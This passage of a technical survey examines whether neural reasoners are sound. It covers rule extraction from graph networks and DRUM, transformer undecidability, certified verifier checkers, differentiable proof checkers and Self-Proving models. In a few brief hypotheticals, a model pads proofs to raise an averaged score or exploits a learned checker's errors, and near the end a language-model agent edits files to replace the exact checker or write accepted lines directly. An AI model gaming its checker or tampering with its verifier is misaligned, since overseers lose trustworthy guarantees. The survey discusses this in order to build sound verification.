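In every ordinary network, every output was unbounded. A network with 99.66% accuracy therefore provably followed no Datalog rule, which shows that accuracy does not imply soundness.

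A single counterexample makes a rule unsound, and that counterexample may need hundreds of neighbours of a kind that no real graph contains. The network may therefore well agree with the rule on nearly every graph it will ever receive. It may also follow rules with exceptions. The small network above, for instance, follows the rule "B(x) if R(x, y) and A(y), and no R-neighbour of x has property C", which Datalog cannot express. The result does show that these networks don't behave like deductive reasoners, because they can drop a correct prediction when the dataset grows, whereas adding premises never stops a conclusion from following.

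Setting weights to zero makes more rules sound, but it can reduce accuracy. Morris and colleagues tested intermediate amounts of zeroing on data that mixed ordinary rules with rules that have exceptions, of the form "T(x, y) if R(x, y) and not S(y, z)". After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to 0, stopping once the required share of outputs could no longer fall when facts were added.

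| Outputs that cannot fall | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary rules followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no requirement | 89.0 | 0 |
| more than 0% | 79.5 | 0 |
| more than 25% | 71.1 | 8 |
| more than 50% | 69.6 | 30 |
| all, with non-negative weights | 66.9 | 52 |

A network with non-negative weights cannot represent exceptions, so it loses accuracy on data with many of them. Where exceptions matter less, the restriction can help. On a benchmark from NELL, a knowledge graph collected from the web, test accuracy rose from 60.4% to 91.9% when all weights had to be non-negative. The size of that gain is uncertain because the validation data gave little basis for choosing a threshold.

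### Scoring functions

The networks above need an extra vertex for each pair of constants whose relation they predict, and in practice only pairs that some fact already connects get one. A more common design computes one vector per constant and passes two vectors to a scoring function, which returns a number for each relation. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the finite test to this design. The test still works if increasing the vectors' entries never lowers the score.

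Many scoring functions meet this condition once their weights are non-negative, but others, such as TransE, never do. TransE scores a relation by −‖h + r − t‖, where h and t are the vectors of the two constants and r is the vector of the relation. In one dimension with r = 0, setting h = t = 1 gives the best possible score, 0, and raising h to 2 lowers the score to −1.

A scoring function can also force a network to follow unintended rules. DistMult multiplies the corresponding entries of h, r and t and adds up the products, so swapping h and t leaves the score unchanged. If a network with DistMult follows the rule "parent(X, Y) if father(X, Y)", it also follows "parent(Y, X) if father(X, Y)". From father(abe, homer), it predicts that Homer is Abe's parent.

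The grandfather rule runs into a deeper problem, whatever the scoring function. Suppose a dataset describes two unrelated families of the same shape:

```
father(abe, homer)    parent(homer, bart)
father(ned, todd)     parent(todd, tim)
```

A graph network that distinguishes constants only by their connections computes the same vector for Ned as for Abe. If it correctly predicts grandfather(abe, bart), it also wrongly predicts grandfather(ned, bart), because the two scores are identical. The network in an earlier section that scored 100% on single families made the same mistake. A proof that such a network follows the grandfather rule therefore also shows that the network is unsound.

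Morris and colleagues prove that, in monotonic networks that take the maximum over neighbours, a rule that links X to Y through a third person can be sound only if a more general rule, whose conditions on X and on Y share no variable, is also sound. An example of the more general rule is "grandfather(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and parent(W, Y)".

In their experiments with maximum aggregation, restricting the networks to be monotonic usually lowered accuracy by a few points on data generated from rules and raised it on standard benchmarks. With RESCAL, which scores h and t through a matrix, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.6% on one WordNet dataset with added rules and rose from 58.8% to 91.0% on a Freebase benchmark.

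The number of sound rules is a poor measure of a network's quality. For a network trained on NELL with a small neural network called NAM as its scoring function, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one body atom were sound. The network found every true fact in the test, but only 51.7% of its predictions were correct. Almost any rule is sound for a network that predicts nearly everything, as this one did.

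### Networks that average their neighbours

Many graph networks average the vectors of each node's neighbours, and are not monotonic even with non-negative weights. Suppose the value of B at x is 0.6 times the proportion of x's R-neighbours that have property A. If x has one R-neighbour, and it has property A, the value is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. Adding an R-neighbour without property A halves the value to 0.3, which is below the threshold.

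Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, prove that very few rules can be sound for such networks. The main idea of the proof fits the same example:

1. Suppose the rule "B(x) if R(x, y) and A(y)" is sound for some averaging network with non-negative weights.
2. The network must then predict B(x) when x has one neighbour with property A and m neighbours without any properties, however large m is.
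3. As m grows, the average approaches that of a vertex whose neighbours all lack properties. The value of B stays at or above the threshold throughout, so its limit does too.
4. The network therefore predicts B(x) even if none of x's neighbours has property A, and the simpler rule "B(x) if R(x, y)" is also sound.

For a broad class of rules without negation, every sound rule provably follows from simple sound rules that mention only the properties of x itself and whether x has any neighbour of a given type. Testing one of these simple rules takes only a single small dataset. The theorem also explains an odd result on the WordNet data with symmetric relations, where averaging networks with non-negative weights reached 100% accuracy although almost no rules were sound for them. The encoding used there has a vertex for each pair, so the symmetry rule connects two different vertices and isn't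 one of the simple rules.

Some of the sound rules had empty bodies, which means that the network makes the rule's prediction for everything in every dataset. Networks trained on LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities, had two such rules on average, and networks trained on a Freebase benchmark had 29. One of the LUBM rules was that everything is a publication. Morris and Horrocks attribute this rule to the lack of incoming edges to publications in LUBM. A publication's vertex therefore receives nothing from its neighbours, so the network must learn to predict "publication" from almost no input. Because the weights are non-negative, every other vertex scores at least as high.

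The LUBM networks classified departments and professors as publications despite a test accuracy of 91.5%. The proofs exposed these errors, which an ordinary test set had missed, and that seems to me the best practical argument for testing rules.

### Rules read off Neural-LP and DRUM

Some networks learn weights that look like rules one could read off directly. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (2017) introduced Neural-LP, which learns both the structure and the weights of rules by gradient descent. *DRUM* (2019) improved on it. Both models represent each predicate by a matrix with a 1 for every pair of constants that the predicate relates. Multiplying the matrices for "contact" and "diagnose" counts, for each person and disease, the contacts of that person who have the disease. The model learns a weight for each predicate at each step, adds up the weighted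 counts and predicts a fact if the total exceeds a threshold β.

To extract rules, one multiplies the weights of a rule's predicates and keeps the rule if the product exceeds a cut-off γ. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) uses a small DRUM model to show why this fails. The model gives weight 1 to "contact" followed by "diagnose" and has a threshold of β = 1.5. The candidate rule "diagnose(X, Y) if contact(X, Z) and diagnose(Z, Y)" therefore has weight 1.

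| Alice's contacts with flu | Score | Model predicts flu for Alice | Rule derives flu for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes |

With a cut-off of γ = 0.5, the extraction keeps the rule, which is unsound for the model because the rule fires after a single contact. With γ = 1.5, the extraction drops the rule, leaving none to explain the prediction after two contacts. Wang and colleagues prove that the extracted rules are always sound if γ is at least β. But some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program at all, because they count matches, which plain Datalog cannot do. When Wang and colleagues set γ = β on 12 benchmark datasets, the extracted rules covered less than 7% of the models' predictions.

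In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022) had already found both problems in Neural-LP. They modified the model so that the extracted rules are always sound and complete for it, and its accuracy on several benchmarks remained comparable to the original's.

For DRUM, Wang and colleagues propose three fixes. The most general adds inequalities, so that the rule for Alice requires contact with two different people who have flu. The resulting rule set is faithful and finite, because matches beyond the number needed to cross the threshold make no difference. However, listing all the rules can take exponential time. A faster method extracts only sound rules that explain the predictions on one fixed dataset.

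The third repair changes the model instead of the extraction. A variant called MMDRUM replaces the sums with maxima, so a second contact adds nothing to the score. A rule is then sound exactly when its weight exceeds β, so rules can be read correctly off the weights. Extraction took less than three minutes on every dataset. But the model's rules can no longer require two separate connections between the same pair, as in "citizen_of(X, Y) if born_in(X, Y) and lives_in(X, Y)". On one NELL dataset, MMDRUM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 31.9%, compared with 85.4% for DRUM. On a dataset of family relations, MMDRUM scored 93.1% and DRUM scored 89.4%.

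Faithful rules can be false here too. The first rule that Wang and colleagues list for MMDRUM on the family data is "brother(X, Y) if brother(X, Z) and brother(Z, Y)". If Homer and Herb are brothers, this rule implies that Homer is his own brother, and because the rule is faithful, the model predicts this too.

*DRUM* identifies a different source of false rules in Neural-LP. For a rule of the maximum length, Neural-LP effectively computes confidence by multiplying one factor per body atom. Changing one factor of the highest product gives the second-highest, so the second-ranked rule must share an atom with the first. In the experiments, the false rule "son(B, A) if brother(B, A)" ranked high because it shared the atom "brother" with the top rule. DRUM removes this restriction by summing several such products.

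The readable rules of neural theorem provers can also be unfaithful, because the prover keeps using the learned vectors. A more recent system, *GLIDR* (Johnson, Kerce and Fekri, 2025), learns rules with branches and cycles, but its differentiable inference is generally not guaranteed to match any particular rule. The paper reports that extracting an explicit rule usually loses some performance.

### Transformers and undecidability

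The finite tests work because the graph networks have restricted weights. No general test of this kind exists for transformers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved this in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* for encoders, which read a whole input and accept or reject it. No algorithm can decide, for every encoder with exact arithmetic, whether some input makes it accept. Verifying soundness includes this question, because proving that a reasoner never accepts a particular false conclusion requires showing that no input of a certain kind makes it accept.

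The undecidability comes from combining exact numbers with inputs of unlimited length. A long enough input can contain the complete record of a computation, and attention lets the encoder compare each position in the record with the matching position in the previous step. For any given program, one can therefore build an encoder that accepts an input exactly when it is a correct record of that program running until it halts. An algorithm that could decide whether such an encoder accepts any input would solve the halting problem.

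Real transformers use numbers with a fixed number of bits. Attention can then no longer distinguish positions in very long inputs, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem becomes decidable. In some settings it is still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve such a problem, even if P = NP. Limiting the length of the input also makes the problem decidable, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of 100 tokens, so trying them all is infeasible.

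Proofs about particular encoders are possible even though the problem is undecidable for encoders in general. Pan and colleagues could prove their hand-constructed SAT-solving transformer correct because they knew what every weight was for. Nobody knows this about a trained transformer, and the undecidability theorem implies that no program can make up for the missing knowledge in every case.

### Rounding errors and certificates

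Programs called verifiers can prove that a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs has a property such as "the output is at least 0.5 for every input in this region". The problem is decidable but NP-complete, so verifiers are large and heavily optimised. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, points out that bugs and numerical imprecision can make even complete verifiers unsound, and that an attacker can exploit this unsoundness.

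Rounding errors can make a verifier's conclusion wrong. Suppose a network accepts if its score is strictly greater than 0.6, and the score is the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In exact arithmetic the score is 0.6, so the network rejects. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding the numbers in this order gives 0.6000000000000001, so the network accepts. Adding them in reverse order gives 0.6, so it rejects. Parallel hardware may change the order between runs. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the network rejects, even if the running program accepts. A verifier that calculates with rounded numbers can also reach a false conclusion about the exact network.

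One remedy is to make the verifier produce a certificate, a written proof that a much simpler program can check. The verifier Marabou does this for ReLU networks. Suppose the output is y = ReLU(0.6a + 0.3c), and the claim is that y ≥ 0.5 whenever a ≥ 1 and c ≥ 0. The verifier assumes the opposite, y < 0.5, and considers two cases:

1. If the ReLU is active, then y = 0.6a + 0.3c. Multiplying a ≥ 1 by 0.6 and c ≥ 0 by 0.3 and adding the results gives y ≥ 0.6, which contradicts y < 0.5.
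2. If the ReLU is inactive, then 0.6a + 0.3c ≤ 0. The same multipliers give 0.6a + 0.3c ≥ 0.6, which is again a contradiction.

The certificate consists of the tree of cases and the multipliers for each case. The Farkas lemma ensures that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding the cases and multipliers can take a very long time, and the tree can become enormous, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

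The first checker for Marabou's certificates was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect its results too. Komendantskaya describes how Desmartin and colleagues built a checker in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover that calculates with exact numbers, and proved the checker correct in the same system. It was the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. A bug in Marabou can still cause a proof to fail, but it can't make the checker accept a false one. However, the guarantee covers the network as an exact mathematical function, not the deployed network, which uses rounded arithmetic.

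The certificate also covers only a function from numbers to numbers, while the property people care about usually involves the system around it. Komendantskaya gives the example of a neural network that controls a car's brakes. A verifier can prove that the network brakes hard enough for certain numerical inputs. Two further proofs must show that these numbers correctly represent the speed and distance, and that braking this hard prevents a collision. For a neural reasoner, the corresponding proofs would have to cover how premises are translated into vectors and how the output is translated back into a verdict. Komendantskaya's group is developing Vehicle, a language for stating all three parts in one place and sending each to a suitable prover. As of 2025, it supported one verifier and one proof assistant.

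## Whether a proof checker can be made differentiable

An exact checker, such as the one for Marabou's certificates, outputs only accept or reject, so a network cannot learn from it by ordinary gradient descent. A differentiable proof checker would replace it with a function that has useful derivatives. The question is whether such a function can accept only proofs that the exact checker would also accept. This is difficult partly because a differentiable function needs continuous input, while a proof is discrete text.

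### Proofs as corners

Suppose the premises are parent(homer, bart) and parent(marge, bart), and the rule is "has_parent(X) if parent(Y, X)". A proof of has_parent(bart) has to cite a premise of the form parent(_, bart), and a network has to fill in the blank. It might give Homer a probability of 0.3, Marge 0.3 and Abe 0.4. All possible triples of probabilities form a triangle whose corners, where one name has probability 1, are the three discrete proofs. The exact checker C accepts the corners for Homer and Marge but rejects the one for Abe, because parent(abe, bart) is not a premise. The other points in the triangle are not proofs, so C is undefined there. With many blanks, the space has many more dimensions, but its corners are still the discrete proofs.

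Let c be a continuous function on the whole space that equals 1 at every valid corner and 0 at every invalid one. On the straight line from an invalid corner to a valid one, c takes every value between 0 and 1. A system therefore needs a threshold to turn the value of c into a verdict and rounding to turn the point into a proof, and the two can disagree. One natural choice for c is the probability that a proof drawn at random from the network's distribution is valid. In the example that probability is 0.6, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 accepts, but rounding the blank to its most probable name gives Abe, which makes the proof invalid.

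The remedy is to round first and score afterwards:

```
Assume:   C is sound, and c(π) = C(π) at every corner π.
Method:   take any point x, round it to a corner r(x),
          and accept if c(r(x)) = 1.
Claim:    the premises entail every conclusion accepted in this way.
```

If the method accepts, then C(r(x)) = c(r(x)) = 1, so r(x) is a correct proof, and the premises entail its last line. The premises and conclusion must not contain blanks, or rounding could produce a correct proof of something else.

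This argument doesn't use the continuity of c, its derivatives, the rounding method or the way the search found x, so it would work equally well if x were random. The gradient helped the search, but the guarantee comes from the last evaluation, which is the exact check because c equals C at the corners, where every coordinate is 0 or 1.

One can sometimes skip the second evaluation. Let c again be the probability that a random draw is valid, and let mᵢ be the probability of the most likely symbol in blank i. The probability that a draw differs from the rounded proof in at least one blank is at most the sum of all the 1 − mᵢ. If the rounded proof is invalid, every valid draw must differ from it, so c can't exceed this sum. A value of c above the sum therefore proves that the rounded proof is valid. With 100 blanks at 0.999 each, the sum is 0.1, so any c above 0.1 is enough. At 0.99 each, the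 sum is 1 and no value of c is enough. Skipping the second evaluation saves no work, however, because it checks only one text, at a corner, while computing c directly from its definition at a point between the corners means adding up the probabilities of all valid proofs, and 100 blanks with 50 options each allow about 10¹⁷⁰ texts.

Some relaxations disagree with the exact checker on fully discrete proofs. Soft unification, for example, gives any two different symbols a similarity above 0, so an invalid discrete proof can still score 0.4. Comparing symbols by the probability that two blanks, filled independently, receive the same symbol does agree with the exact checker, because that probability is 1 for identical symbols and 0 for different ones.

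### Noisy programs in linear logic

The same construction works for whole programs. In linear logic, a proof must use each premise exactly once unless a special symbol marks the premise as reusable, and proofs can also serve as programs. *Encodings of Turing machines in Linear Logic* (Clift and Murfet, 2018) expresses the operation of Turing machines as such proofs, and a companion paper, *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic* (2018), deals with their derivatives. The derivatives make sense because linear logic can be interpreted with formulas as vector spaces and proofs as linear maps. A machine can then run on a mixture of symbols, just as a blank can hold a mixture of names.

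*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) applies this idea to the search for programs. It places discrete programs inside a smooth space, extends the measure of their error to that space, and uses gradient descent to look for points where the error is zero. In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), Murfet and Troiani define the probability that a noisy program gives a wrong output on a given input. They relate exact Turing machines to critical points of a function on the space, where its gradient is zero.

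A small example shows how singularities arise. Suppose a program contains two instructions, either of which can do the job, and they fail independently with probabilities a and b. The program fails with probability ab, which is zero whenever a or b is zero. The programs that never fail therefore lie on two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross where neither instruction ever fails. That crossing is a singularity because the lines do not form a smooth curve there.

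A proof checker is also a program, so if it always halts within a fixed number of steps, the construction gives a smooth version that agrees with it on discrete inputs. The claim about rounding then applies. In the theory, the points between the corners have a precise meaning as programs with some probability of error. But descent can stop at a critical point, and a theorem that locates the exact programs doesn't ensure that descent reaches them.

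### Scoring a hundred steps

Directly calculating the probability that a proof is valid is usually infeasible, so a practical relaxation scores each step separately and combines the scores. Choosing how to combine them creates a dilemma. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and each step scores 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. The last column of the table shows how slightly raising the score of one invalid step affects the combined score when the proof has two invalid steps.

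| Combination | One invalid step | Two invalid steps | Effect of improving one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 per unit |
| Product | 0 | 0 | none |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | none |

Averaging the step scores always provides a gradient, but it gives 0.99 to a 100-step proof with one invalid step, which establishes nothing. That is higher than the score of a valid proof whose steps each score 0.98. A network trained on the average can also raise its score without fixing the invalid step. If it adds 900 valid but pointless steps, such as restatements of a premise, the invalid step lowers the average by only 0.001.

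The product rejects every discrete proof with an invalid step. If exactly one step is invalid, the product gives a useful gradient, because the derivative for that step is the product of the other 99 scores, which is 1. If two steps are invalid, the derivative for every step includes a factor of zero, so all the gradients are zero and training can't begin to repair the proof. The minimum lacks shadow-lifting, which is a similar defect.

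Taking logarithms helps only if no score is exactly 0. If invalid steps score 0.01 instead, the loss −Σ ln sᵢ has a derivative of −100 for each invalid step and −1 for each valid step that scores 1, which is a useful training signal. But the product no longer agrees with the exact checker at the corners. A proof with one invalid step scores 0.01 if its other steps score 1, while a valid 100-step proof whose steps each score 0.95 gets 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so no threshold can accept the valid proof and reject the invalid one.

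A system can avoid this dilemma by using different functions for training and for accepting proofs. It can train on the average or the logarithms of the step scores, then round the proof and accept it only if every step scores 1. For discrete proofs whose steps score 0 or 1, this is the exact check. If the exact check has to come last, one can also leave it unrelaxed during training and get the learning signal another way.

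### Exact verdicts with substitute gradients

The simplest way is to run the exact function forwards, which keeps every verdict exact, and substitute a made-up derivative when going backwards. The straight-through estimator, for instance, treats the derivative of a step function as 1. In the example from the first section, a valid step had u = −0.3, the checker rejected it, and the derivative was 0. With the substitute, the derivative of the loss (1 − output)² with respect to u is −2. If each update subtracts 0.1 times the derivative, u moves to −0.1 and then to 0.1, where the checker accepts the step.

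Another method evaluates the exact function at two inputs and uses the slope of the line through the two resulting points. The loss is 1 at u = −0.3 and 0 at u = 0.2, so the slope is −2.

A substitute derivative is not the gradient of the loss, so the usual convergence theorems do not apply. It may also fail to solve the problem in the previous subsection. If the verdict is the product of two steps' values and both steps fail, each step's substitute derivative is still multiplied by the other step's value, which is 0, so one would have to replace the product as well.

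### SMTLayer

In *Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) get the learning signal from an exact solver. An SMT solver decides whether a formula that combines propositional logic with theories such as arithmetic has a solution. Their SMTLayer puts the solver Z3 on top of a neural network. It converts each of the network's outputs to true or false according to its sign, inserts these values into a formula the designer wrote, and returns the solver's answer. The result changes only when an output changes sign, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

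In the backward pass, the layer uses the solver to find out which of the network's outputs were wrong. Suppose the formula is "Mary calls if and only if the alarm sounds and she hears it", and the network judges the two conditions from sensor readings:

1. **Mary called, but the network judged that the alarm sounded and she did not hear it.** The second judgement alone contradicts the label. Such a minimal set of contradictory judgements is an unsatisfiable core. The layer pushes the second judgement towards true and sends no gradient for the first.
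2. **Mary did not call, but the network judged both conditions true.** Neither judgement contradicts the label alone, so the core contains both. The layer pushes both towards false, although one of them may be right.

An alternative backward pass keeps the judgements in which the network is most confident, as far as the label permits. In the second case, with outputs of 2.0 for the alarm and 0.5 for hearing it, it would push only the judgement about hearing towards false. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this version, stochastic gradient descent comes within any chosen distance of the best achievable loss. The theorem requires a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and it requires each label to fit exactly one combination of judgements. The alarm formula violates the second requirement because three combinations explain why Mary did not call. Adding digits violates it too, because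 9 is both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6. This requirement effectively rules out reasoning shortcuts in advance.

The experiments mostly went well, and they trained the networks with unsatisfiable cores, which the theorem does not cover. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. SMTLayer and Scallop are given the rules, while SATNet has to learn them from examples.

| Task | SMTLayer | SATNet | Scallop |
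|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits, trained only on pairs of equal digits | 98.1 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Adding two digits, trained on all pairs | 98.5 | 96.7 | 98.6 |
| Solving ax + b = c, symbols read one at a time | 98.2 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| The same, whole equation read at once | 25.4 | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| Completing a Sudoku from images | 79.1 | 63.2 | – |

With SMTLayer, a network learned to recognize individual digits from a very limited set of digit combinations. When the network received the whole equation at once, it instead learned patterns specific to the training equations, and the solver then reasoned correctly from misidentified symbols.

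A second comparison used Sudoku puzzles in text form, which involve no reading errors. Z3 alone solved all of them, SATNet's differentiable solver solved 98.3%, and a method that used the constraints only during training solved 28.0%. SATNet's result is impressive for a system that had to learn the rules, but the puzzles it missed show that its relaxed solver is not exact.

### Rewarding accepted proofs

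Reinforcement learning needs even less from the checker than SMTLayer does, because a single accept or reject is enough. Suppose a network with parameters θ writes the proof π with probability P_θ(π). The probability J that the checker accepts, and its gradient, are

```
J(θ)   =  Σ P_θ(π)·C(π)
∇J(θ)  =  Σ P_θ(π)·C(π)·∇ ln P_θ(π)
```

where the sums run over all proofs. The second line follows from the first because the derivative of P is P times the derivative of ln P. The checker contributes only a 0 or a 1, and nobody has to differentiate it. To estimate the gradient, the program samples proofs, runs the checker on each, and averages C(π)·∇ ln P_θ(π) over the samples.

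J is the relaxation from the beginning of this section, the probability that a randomly drawn proof is valid. Reinforcement learning therefore uses gradient ascent on a differentiable version of the checker, but it runs only the exact checker, at the corners. In the example with Bart's parents, J starts at 0.6. If the network's output layer is a softmax, one full gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities of Homer, Marge and Abe from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. Abe is then no longer the most probable name, so rounding gives a valid proof.

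The method struggles when valid proofs are rare. A network that gets each step right with probability 0.9 writes a flawless 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts, and the rejected attempts contribute nothing to the estimate. This is the vanishing-product problem in another form. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore first train the network to imitate proofs that a verifier has accepted, and use reinforcement learning only once the network succeeds reasonably often. They call the second stage reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. A variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has since become a common way to train language models.

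### Learned checkers

A neural network trained to judge proofs is also a differentiable checker. A process reward model, for example, scores each step of a written solution, so a network that writes proofs gets feedback before the end. Amit and colleagues report that in earlier experiments on a set of mathematics problems, training on intermediate steps worked better than training on outcomes alone. But a learned checker is generally not guaranteed to agree with the exact one at every corner, so the claim about rounding does not apply.

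Optimising against such a checker makes its errors matter more, because the gradient points towards higher scores whether they come from better proofs or from mistakes in the checker. The BERT model in an earlier section had partly learned that atoms are more likely to follow in problems with many rules. A proof writer trained against a checker with the same bias could improve its score by adding irrelevant rules.

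*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) uses a benchmark called *ProofGrid* to measure how well language models check formal proofs. Most of the tasks use a small proof language whose complete rules fit in a short prompt, and an exact checker determines the right answers. In the original tests, GPT-5 correctly judged 86% of 300 propositional proofs, while GPT-4o got 54% right, barely better than guessing. On proofs made of equations, models also had to explain every step of a correct proof or locate the first error in an incorrect one. GPT-5 scored 67% on these and GPT-4o scored 4%.

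*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) extended the tests to newer models and longer proofs. The short proofs average about 30 lines, and half of them are correct. The 50 long proofs have 720 to 987 lines, with subproofs nested about five deep, and nine of them contain a single error. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

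| Model | Short, yes or no | Short, first error identified | Long, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 94 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 92 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 | 92 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 23 | – |
| Answering "correct" every time | 50 | – | 82 |

On the long proofs, all four models did worse than a program that accepts every proof. Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 15 wrong verdicts. It can have accepted at most nine invalid proofs, so it must have rejected at least six valid ones. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

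A highly accurate checker can still be easy to defeat, because a prover can submit many invalid proofs and keep the ones the checker wrongly accepts. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 short proofs, making it close to the trivially sound system that rejects everything, while Llama 3.1 accepted 84%. The best models made more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections.

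Unlike an exact checker, a model can even give different verdicts on the same step. In one proof, GPT-5 rejected a step from "not (not A and C)" to "A or not C" because the rules require the double negation to be removed in a separate step. In another proof, it accepted a step with the same fault.

This inconsistency also matters for language models trained to check their own proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models sometimes write a correct proof and then reject it when asked to check it. Leniency towards their own invalid proofs would be worse for soundness, but the evidence for it is weak. The model o3 accepted its own invalid proofs 33 percentage points more often than it accepted Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the sample was too small to rule out chance, and Gemini was not more lenient towards its own.

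Prover–verifier games train a prover and a verifier together, so that the verifier trains against a prover that tries to mislead it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies when the equilibria of such games correspond to valid proof systems. However, a theorem about equilibria applies to a trained verifier only if training reaches an equilibrium.

### Self-Proving models

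Amit and colleagues avoid this difficulty by not training the verifier at all. A Self-Proving model gives an answer y to an input x and then tries to convince a fixed verification algorithm V, possibly over several rounds of questions, that y is correct. Their paper appeared at a conference in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, which names the main distinction:

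- **Soundness belongs to V and holds in the worst case.** As in the interactive proofs described earlier, a soundness error s bounds the chance that V accepts a wrong answer. A person proves this bound before any training takes place.
- **Verifiability belongs to the model and holds on average.** It is the probability β that V accepts the model's answer to an input drawn from a given distribution. Training can only estimate and improve it.

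Together they imply that the model's answers are correct with probability at least β − s. Running V on a particular answer also gives the user evidence about that answer, whereas an accuracy figure describes only the average.

Their test case is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. Bézout's theorem guarantees that the greatest common divisor of a and b can be written as ia + jb for some integers i and j. The model outputs its answer y along with i and j, and the verifier V checks that y divides both numbers and that ia + jb = y. For 12 and 18, the answer 6 comes with the proof −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. The answer 3 also divides both numbers, but it has no proof because every sum of the form 12i + 18j is a multiple of 6. In general, any common divisor of a and b also divides ia + jb, so no common divisor can exceed y. V therefore never accepts a wrong answer, and s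 = 0.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters in several ways:

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Accepted proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6 | 96.0 |

In the second row, about 38% of all answers were correct but came without a valid proof, so the verifier rejected them. The system was sound at every stage, and training only made it more complete. Reinforcement learning improved it slowly, over four million iterations, while each method that imitates proofs used 100,000. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, which computes i and j. Models trained on only the first few of these steps also proved answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps, so they had learned to do more than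 copy the examples.

Amit and colleagues prove that training on accepted proofs converges, but only under assumptions that include a form of convexity, which deep networks generally lack. They leave the convergence of reinforcement learning to future work. If training fails, the model proves fewer of its answers, but V still rejects wrong answers.

The guarantee assumes that V carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines what happens when the verifier is a person who may make mistakes while reviewing an answer. The guarantee also requires a separate verifier for each task, and many tasks, such as judging whether an essay is good, have none. For logical entailment, an exact proof checker is a verifier with s = 0 that needs only one round. Amit and colleagues count models that write proofs in formal languages such as Lean as Self-Proving.

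## Neural search followed by an exact proof checker

An earlier section showed that a system is sound if only a sound exact checker can accept a finished proof, however bad the network that writes the proofs. The same holds when the network and the checker alternate at every step. The network determines only which results the system finds and how quickly.

### The separation result

Let Γ be the set of premises and S the set of accepted lines, which starts as Γ. At each step, a network with parameters θ proposes a new line and names the lines of S from which it should follow. The checker adds the new line to S only if one of its inference rules permits the step.

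```
Assume:  every inference rule of the checker is sound,
         and only the checker can add lines to S.
Claim:   for every θ, and after any number of steps,
         Γ entails every line in S.
```

1. At the start, S contains only the premises, and Γ entails each of those.
2. Suppose Γ entails every line in S, and the network proposes a line ℓ. If the checker rejects ℓ, S stays the same.
3. If the checker accepts ℓ, then ℓ follows by a sound rule from lines in S. Those lines are true in every interpretation that makes Γ true, so ℓ is too.
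4. By induction, the claim holds after any number of steps.

The argument does not depend on θ, so it covers any network, even one that changes during the search. But it assumes that only the checker can add lines to S, and this assumption can fail. A language model agent may be able to edit files on the machine that runs the checker, and could then replace the checker or write a line into S directly.

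Two papers from August 2026 prove versions of this result. One contains Mannucci's theorem, introduced earlier, about two networks that play against each other. The theorem, which he calls neural admissibility, assumes that both networks choose only legal moves and never issue a verdict themselves. The proof works because the soundness of a verdict depends only on the structure under examination, not on how the players arrived at it.

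His experiments are too small to support conclusions about performance. One network has to build a function s such that s(s(s(x))) = x for every x, but s(a) ≠ a for one element a. A cycle works with three elements. No such function exists with two, because swapping the elements three times is the same as swapping them once. Training could not have affected which network won, although it changed the parameters of both.

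Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *ProofEvolve*, prove the result for Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof. In their system, a language model splits goals into subgoals, repairs rejected steps and applies lemmas from earlier problems. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The kernel and the mathematical library stay fixed, every target is a well-formed statement, and any steps already present at the start have passed the kernel.
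- The kernel has accepted a proof of every lemma in the system's initial collection.
- New steps and lemmas enter only through operations that the kernel checks.

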